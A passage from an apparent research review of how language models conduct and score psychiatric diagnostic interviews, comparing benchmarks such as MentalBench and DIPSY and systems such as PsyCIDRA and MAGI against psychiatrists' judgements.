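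It is also unclear what made the interviews better. Psychologists who read a sample of Terra's transcripts rated the improved interviewer higher for rapport and flow, but about the same for diagnostic questioning. In interviews with 101 human volunteers in Iran, they rated its diagnostic questioning slightly lower than the plain version's (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5). The gain may have come from patients disclosing more to a smoother interviewer, or from a few well-placed questions that a general rating doesn't capture.

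On balance, the data suggest that failure to ask is the larger problem for current models, but not the only one. In *MentalHospital*, GPT-5.5 elicited 69.1% of interview items, nine points fewer than the trainees' 78.2%, but its diagnoses scored 23 points lower. Part of that difference may come from which items it missed or which tests it didn't order. The rest would have to come from how it interpreted what it had learned.

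### What sound and video could add

None of these experiments shows how well a model reads a patient's manner, because none of the models saw or heard a patient. Simulated patients can't show it either, because they have no face or voice. When two psychologists interviewed Mohammadi and colleagues' simulated patients by text, their first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 of 30 interviews, but this doesn't measure how much an expert loses by interviewing a real patient by text. Mohammadi and colleagues say their typed interviews with real people could not capture appearance, facial expression, movement or voice, among other things, and that a patient's own description of these features is no substitute.

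Sound would restore the pace, pauses, volume and tone of speech. Video would add the face, posture, movement and dress. In the example of the woman who has hardly slept, sound alone would probably distinguish the slow answer from the pressured one.

The most direct way to measure the benefit would be for one model to rate the same interviews twice, first from the transcript alone and then from the transcript and recording together. Researchers with access to the original recordings from the depression and cancer studies could run this comparison. If apparent sadness was harder to rate than reported sadness only because the model couldn't see the patient, the recording would improve apparent sadness ratings by about 0.17 points on average for a model like Qwen2.5 72B. The gain could be much larger for the few patients who deny being ill without changing the average much.

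Such a comparison would also need to check the model's descriptions of the patient against the recording. A model that finds signs of depression in the words of an interview could report a sad expression that the patient never had, much as the image-reading models in Aachen reported nonexistent findings that fitted their diagnoses.

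## Psychiatric interviews: choosing questions, weighing disorders and knowing when to stop

A model might detect from a recording that the sleepless woman is talking too fast. But psychiatric diagnoses also depend on facts that someone has to ask about, such as whether she had a similar week five years ago, how long her low spells last and whether she can still do her job.

### One set of symptoms, several diagnoses

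Suppose the 34-year-old woman reports low mood, loss of interest, tiredness, poor sleep and poor concentration. These are five of the nine DSM-5 symptoms, enough for a major depressive episode, but her answers to a few more questions could still lead to quite different diagnoses.

| What else she reports | Where DSM-5 points |
|---|---|
| The symptoms began two months ago and disrupt her work | Major depressive disorder |
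| She has felt like this on most days for over two years | Persistent depressive disorder |
| She once had four days of raised mood and unusual energy that other people noticed | Bipolar II disorder |
| On closer questioning she has only three of the symptoms, and they began after her divorce | Adjustment disorder |
| The symptoms began when she started a new medicine | Depressive disorder caused by a medicine |
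| The symptoms neither distress her much nor get in the way of her life | No disorder |

A diagnosis of major depressive disorder depends partly on what the patient has not experienced, such as a manic episode. Patients rarely bring this up themselves, so the interviewer has to think of the alternative diagnosis, ask about it and get a "no".

### Errors with every fact supplied

*MentalBench* tests whether models can apply such criteria when they don't have to ask for information. With psychiatrists' help, its developers turned the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into a database of 84 symptoms and 87 sets of rules for telling one disorder from another. Language models then wrote 24,750 cases from this database. Some are charts that meet every criterion for one disorder, and others are patients' own accounts that mention only some of the symptoms.

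The remaining cases test how models handle overlap between disorders. In the ambiguous cases, the details fit two disorders and the right answer names both. In the resolved cases, an added clue shows which disorder fits, for example by showing whether a depressed patient's raised moods amount to a manic episode. In both types, the models could choose one or more of four options and scored only if they chose the exact set of right answers.

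| Model | Chart | Patient's account | Ambiguous case | Resolved case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3% | 91.2% | 15.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT 5.1 | 94.4% | 90.4% | 22.5% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% | 88.2% | 35.2% | 59.8% |
| GPT 4o | 74.6% | 80.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.9% | 84.1% | 52.5% | 9.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 89.7% | 77.8% | 55.4% | 2.5% |

For the best models, the drop between charts and patients' accounts mentioned at the start of this report was only three to six points. The overlap cases were much harder, and the scores in the last two columns move in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to name one disorder, which is right for resolved cases and wrong for ambiguous ones, while Qwen 3 8B tended to name two. The models did far better on the resolved cases when the instructions stated that only one answer was correct, so they could apply the criteria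 but could not determine from the case how many diagnoses the evidence supported.

The mistakes clustered where disorders share symptoms. Models mixed up major depressive disorder with adjustment disorder and with bipolar disorder, and often missed persistent depressive disorder, which differs from major depression mainly in how long it lasts. They also confused schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder with psychotic features. Telling those three apart depends on whether the patient has had psychotic symptoms outside episodes of depression or mania.

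The test's scoring penalises caution. The patients' accounts are deliberately written to fall below the DSM-5 threshold, with perhaps three symptoms of depression instead of five, but the scoring counts depression as correct and has no option for saying there is too little information. A psychiatrist would ask about the other six symptoms before deciding.

Models name too many disorders when they have no list of options to choose from. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Karthik Sarma's group at the University of California, San Francisco. The group gave three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, cases from a published casebook of 93 and asked for the most likely diagnoses. GPT-4o found about 77% of the casebook's diagnoses, but only about 40% of the diagnoses the models offered were right.

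The group then turned the branching charts in a professional handbook into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted a given time. The model answered each question about the case, and its answers led along the branches to a diagnosis. The share of its diagnoses that were correct rose to about 65%, while the share of disorders it found fell to about 71%. For every 100 disorders in the cases, it made about 71 right diagnoses and 38 wrong ones, compared with 77 right and 115 wrong with the plain prompt.

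The charts worked only after the researchers reworded some questions. At first the models confused substance use with the side effects of medicines, and misread "ego-dystonic", a term for thoughts that feel alien to the person having them. The models are now old. Sarma told Dolan that diagnosing written cases is much easier than diagnosing real patients, and that the models would probably perform much worse in practice.

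### Facts that arrive in stages

*Ask Before You Diagnose* comes closer to an interview. It uses 1,048 real notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, each divided into up to five sections, from the presenting symptoms to other relevant illnesses. Two psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which a diagnosis was justified, and a third settled disagreements about whether the note contained enough information for a diagnosis.

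The psychiatrists judged about 9% of the notes insufficient for a diagnosis even when complete. Most models still gave a diagnosis for more than 60% of these, although they were instructed to abstain if the evidence was too thin. Gemma 3 27B did so for over 90%. Mistral 3.1 24B abstained more often on these notes, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the notes that the psychiatrists considered sufficient.

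The researchers also looked at whether models asked for more information after the first section when the prompt didn't invite them to. In the cases where the psychiatrists wanted more information, GPT-5.4 requested it about a quarter of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 over half the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 10% of the time. The prompt asked for a diagnosis, so some models may have been following that instruction.

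The psychiatrists did not always agree with each other either. When both thought a note was sufficient, they chose the same detailed ICD-10 code (the previous edition of the WHO manual) in 79.9% of cases and the same broad group of disorders in 89.5%.

### Facts that come only when asked for

With the Romanian notes, the model received the next section whenever it asked for something, whatever it asked about. Shin, Kang and colleagues removed that help in *DIPSY* (November 2026). They took 115 profiles from the *MentalBench* database, five for each of its 23 disorders, and gave each profile three different life stories, making 345 simulated patients.

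Each simulated patient opens with one symptom. Experts excluded 25 symptoms, such as the inflated self-esteem of mania, as openings because people seldom see a doctor about them. After every question, the software identifies the one item in the hidden profile that the question is about. A separate step, given only that item, then writes the reply. If nothing in the profile matches, the patient says they are unsure or have not noticed anything of the kind. Researchers can therefore trace every new fact to the question that obtained it, and the patient can't reveal the whole illness in response to a vague question.

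The model playing the doctor lists its candidate diagnoses at each turn, then either asks one more question or stops and diagnoses. It has at most 20 turns. The table shows the results when GPT 5.6 Terra played the patient.

| Model as doctor | Turns | Question score | Evidence score | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 75.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 15.1 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 73.9% |
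| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.3 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 71.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.5 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 41.5% |

A question raises the question score if the patient has not already answered it and it could either separate the model's candidate diagnoses or check a required symptom. Llama 3.3 70B used nearly all its turns and had the lowest question score, so most questions in its long interviews could not narrow the list of diagnoses.

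Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4 differed by only seven patients in accuracy, but GPT 5.4 took almost twice as many turns, apparently because it was slow to stop. In one interview with a patient with generalised anxiety disorder, its list of candidates matched the evidence from the fifth turn onwards, yet it kept asking questions until the limit. At the fourth turn it asked whether the worry was hard to control, which the patient had already described in the opening message. Gemini 3.8 Flash took seven turns to diagnose another patient who had the same disorder, and each of its scored questions earned full marks.

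GPT 5.4's extra turns gave it a slightly higher evidence score, 0.73 against 0.69, but this advantage disappeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro played the patients. In that setting, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.72 in 6.9 turns and GPT 5.4 scored 0.70 in 10.6. Interviews were shorter with Gemini, possibly because its replies averaged 60 words and Terra's averaged 40. In each setting, the model that played the patients also judged the evidence, so the figures reflect both the doctor's skill and the simulator's behavior.

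Shin and colleagues also found that, among interviews that ended correctly, those with a better early list of candidates were slightly shorter. Going from the worst possible list score (0) to the best (1) was associated with 2.7 fewer turns.

### Right diagnoses with too little behind them

The evidence score measures how much of the support for the model's own diagnosis came out in the interview, whether or not the diagnosis is right. It starts with symptoms:

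symptom score = (2*m* + *o*) ÷ (2*M* + *O*)

Here *M* and *O* are the numbers of mandatory and optional symptoms listed for the disorder, and *m* and *o* are the numbers the patient confirmed. The evidence score averages this figure with a 1 or 0 for each further requirement, such as duration or impairment.

Suppose depression had two mandatory symptoms, seven optional ones and two further requirements: how long the symptoms have lasted and how they affect the patient's life. Mandatory symptoms count double, so a model that confirms both of them and three optional ones gets (4 + 3) ÷ (4 + 7), or 0.64. If it also establishes the two further requirements, its evidence score is (0.64 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.88. If it asks about neither, the score is 0.21, although the diagnosis may be the same and may well be correct.

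Five symptoms already meet the DSM-5 threshold, so a sufficient interview can score below 1 on this formula, and a score of 0.73 does not mean that a quarter of the necessary evidence was missing. The score can also be too high, because it takes the further requirements from a checklist that the doctor model fills in about its own interview. The judge compares the checklist with the criteria but apparently not with the conversation, so a model that invented "for the past two months" would get credit for it.

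Every simulated patient in *DIPSY* fully meets the criteria for one of the 23 disorders, so a model that recognises the typical picture of depression can skip the question about duration without losing accuracy. In a clinic, skipping it would make the model much less accurate. Suppose 100 people report low mood, poor sleep and tiredness, and 50 have major depression, 15 have bipolar disorder, 20 have an adjustment disorder and 15 have no disorder. A model that diagnoses depression in all of them after two questions is wrong about 50, and its transcripts for those people look the same as the rest. These mistakes matter for treatment, since an antidepressant given alone can trigger mania in some people with bipolar disorder.

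Correct diagnoses with thin support were fairly uncommon in *DIPSY*. Wrong diagnoses with good support were a bigger problem for the weaker models, making up 19% of Qwen3 235B's interviews and 30% of Llama 3.3 70B's. In one interview, the patient had bipolar II disorder, but by the seventh turn Qwen3 235B was considering only major depression. Two turns later the patient described taking on extra work and sending people ideas unprompted, which suggests a mild form of mania. The model kept asking about depression, got answers that fit, and diagnosed depression with an evidence score of 1.00.

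A perfect score was possible because the formula counts only the evidence that supports a diagnosis. A clinician who reads only the model's list of supporting symptoms would be misled in the same way. The evidence against depression was in the transcript, so the model erred here by ignoring one of the patient's answers, whereas models that answered early in general medical tests mostly did so before the deciding facts had come up.

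### Notes, a reference book and the option of no diagnosis

A model might avoid that error by writing down what it has not yet ruled out. PsyCIDRA, a two-part system built by Mohammadi and colleagues, gives its interviewer a private notepad for recording evidence, topics covered, unresolved points, provisional diagnoses and a plan for the next one to three questions. The interviewer is instructed to preserve timing and denials, so that "no spells of high energy" is not reduced to "energy discussed".

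The interviewer can also look up the ICD-11 requirements for a disorder during the interview and consult 60 short guides written by experts. The guide for guarded patients, for example, recommends asking shorter questions and respecting a refusal. If the conversation reveals an urgent danger, a safety tool stops the interview, shows a message about where to get help and flags the session for a person to review.

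When the interview ends, the diagnosing component receives the transcript but not the notes. A mistaken note can still influence the questions, but it can't enter the diagnosis as if the patient had said it. The diagnosing component has to mark each piece of evidence as present, denied, unclear or never assessed before it ranks disorders. It may then offer up to three diagnoses or none.

After finalizing the design, Mohammadi and colleagues ran PsyCIDRA on 81 separate cases, a better test than the 53 development cases described earlier. Its first diagnosis was exactly right in 49 of the 81 (60.5%), compared with 42 (51.9%) for the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with plain instructions. Another sample could easily narrow or widen this gap. Both versions scored more than 20 percentage points lower than on the development cases. One likely reason is that more than half of the new cases fell outside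 anxiety, obsessive-compulsive and mood disorders, compared with 9 of the 53 earlier ones.

The comparison can't show whether the notepad was what helped, because the plain version also lacked the guides and the reference material.

### One hundred and one volunteers

The team then recruited adult volunteers in Iran through a website. Of the 143 who registered, 101 completed an interview that the researchers could analyse, 49 with PsyCIDRA's interviewer and 52 with the plain one. The software assigned the version at random. Two psychologists read each transcript without knowing which version had produced it, and decided whether it supported a diagnosis.

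PsyCIDRA agreed with them on whether to offer a diagnosis in 39 of its 49 interviews (79.6%), and the plain version agreed in 34 of 52 (65.4%). The two groups contained different people, and a 14-point gap could arise by chance in groups this small.

The researchers also ran both diagnosing components on all 101 transcripts, which avoids the problem of comparing separate groups. The two psychologists had found too little support for a diagnosis in 58 of them. PsyCIDRA's component also gave no diagnosis in 39 of those 58, while the plain one gave none in only 27 and so diagnosed more than half. On the other 43 transcripts, PsyCIDRA's component ranked the psychologists' main diagnosis first in 29 cases and the plain one in 26. PsyCIDRA's advantage came mostly from diagnosing fewer people, much as the branching charts had reduced overdiagnosis in San Francisco.

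PsyCIDRA's component still offered a diagnosis for 19 of the 58. Withholding a diagnosis does not mean the person was well, since a transcript may lack support for one simply because the interviewer never asked the right question.

That possibility also limits what agreement can show. The psychologists did not meet the volunteers and knew only what the model's questions had brought out. If the interviewer never asked about past mania, neither the psychologists nor the diagnosing component could find any, and the study would count their shared mistake as agreement. The slightly lower ratings for PsyCIDRA's diagnostic questioning, mentioned earlier, give some reason for this concern. Having clinicians interview each volunteer separately would have exposed such omissions.

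The participants were self-selected volunteers, not a sample of psychiatric patients. Of the 43 whose transcripts supported a diagnosis, 41 had a mood, anxiety or stress-related condition, so the study provides almost no evidence about psychosis. Reviewers raised safety concerns about three of PsyCIDRA's 49 interviews and two of the plain version's 52. In two of the three PsyCIDRA interviews, the concern was how it had handled a crisis.

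### Following a fixed interview

Long before language models, clinicians used structured interviews to avoid forgetting questions. A trained interviewer works through a set list, and the answers determine which branch comes next. *MAGI* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automated one of the best-known structured interviews, the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI), which takes a human interviewer 15 to 30 minutes.

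One component of MAGI holds the list of items and chooses the next one. Another words the question to suit the conversation, so it might ask a participant who has mentioned hobbies whether they still enjoy them. A third checks whether the reply settles the item, and a fourth writes the diagnosis with the supporting passages. If the participant changes the subject, the software returns to the item. After five turns without a clear reply, it offers a choice between two set answers.

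The clearest gain is that nobody can leave out a required question. Any sign of suicidal thoughts leads to the questions about self-harm, regardless of how the conversation has gone. Two people who complete the same interview have also answered the same questions, which makes their results comparable.

There is little evidence that the resulting conversations are better. In a test with simulated participants, experts rated MAGI's coverage at 3.50 out of 5 and that of a model given plain instructions at 3.35.

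The study's larger experiment used 1,002 interviews collected through university mental health services and compared three ways of having a model read them. When GPT-4o could choose its own method, it agreed poorly with psychologists about suicide risk (a kappa of 0.36). When it had to check each criterion in turn and link it to the participant's words, agreement rose to 0.94. For depression it rose from 0.34 to 0.54, and for generalised anxiety it did not improve (0.84 and 0.83). A set procedure can evidently help a model apply a threshold. The experiment did not test whether a fixed interview gets more information from participants than an unstructured one.

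Asking every question also does not ensure that the model judges the answers well. Bi and colleagues present one diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder as an example of transparent reasoning. DSM-5 requires worry on more days than not for at least six months. The participant is quoted as saying that the worry occurs "every few days", and the model treated this as meeting the requirement "through cumulative frequency analysis". It also counted stomach spasms as muscle tension. Other parts of the interview may have supplied better evidence, but linking a quotation to each criterion can make a doubtful judgement look as if it had been checked.

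Structured interviews also have drawbacks. Forcing a choice between two answers can turn "I'm not sure" into a symptom or a denial, whereas PsyCIDRA's report can leave the point unclear. A fixed list also covers only the disorders on it. MAGI's test covered depression, two kinds of anxiety and suicide risk, and Bi and colleagues note that it needs work on people who have several disorders at once. If the tired woman mentioned that she wears a coat indoors, a list of psychiatric items would not prompt a follow-up question.

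Some systems combine the two approaches. Mohammadi and colleagues describe TalkToAlba, which starts with open conversation and then asks set DSM-5 questions for nine disorders. Its developers tested it on 303 people but compared its results with earlier diagnoses that those people reported themselves, so the test could not show whether the open conversation or the set questions improved the assessment.

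### Checking an intake interviewer before patients meet it

A hospital that wants to use any of these designs needs a way to compare it with its own clinicians. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, published by a Johns Hopkins University team in September 2026, reports a small trial of such a check. Six clinicians and GPT-4o interviewed the same simulated patients by text, and GPT-4o had about as many messages as the clinicians had used on average. The team scored ten background facts, including family history, living situation and use of alcohol and other drugs, along with a safety concern hidden in each case.

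GPT-4o elicited 22 of the 25 facts that were true of its patients (88.0%), and the clinicians elicited 7 of 18 (38.9%). The time limit may explain some of this gap, because the clinicians had 20 minutes for an interview that routinely takes over an hour at Johns Hopkins. They may have sensibly spent that time on the patient's distress before asking about employment.

The check also counted answers recorded on topics that nobody had raised. There were 21 in GPT-4o's ten interviews and 5 in the clinicians' six. All of them recorded that a problem was absent, much as a scribe might write "denies shortness of breath" when nobody had asked about it. Nearly all were correct, because most people don't have any given problem, so an accuracy score doesn't reveal that they were guesses. GPT-4o appears to have filled in the scoring form from the transcripts for both groups, so some of the guesses may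 have come from the scoring and not from the interviewers.

GPT-4o's handling of suicide risk was more worrying. It identified the safety concern in nine of ten interviews, and the clinicians did so in three of six. But it established the relevant details in only three of those nine, compared with two of three for the clinicians. In six interviews the patient disclosed something and GPT-4o moved on without acknowledging it. When it asked one patient about self-harm, the patient replied "I just get tired of everything sometimes", and GPT-4o then asked about concentration. A clinician who got a similar reply from the same simulated patient stayed with the subject for six turns, asking about hopelessness, thoughts of death and finally whether the patient had the means.

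Two cases and six clinicians are too few to rank interviewers, and GPT-4o is no longer a current model. The team proposes that each hospital run the same cases on every candidate system and rerun them whenever the model, its instructions or the clinical standards change.
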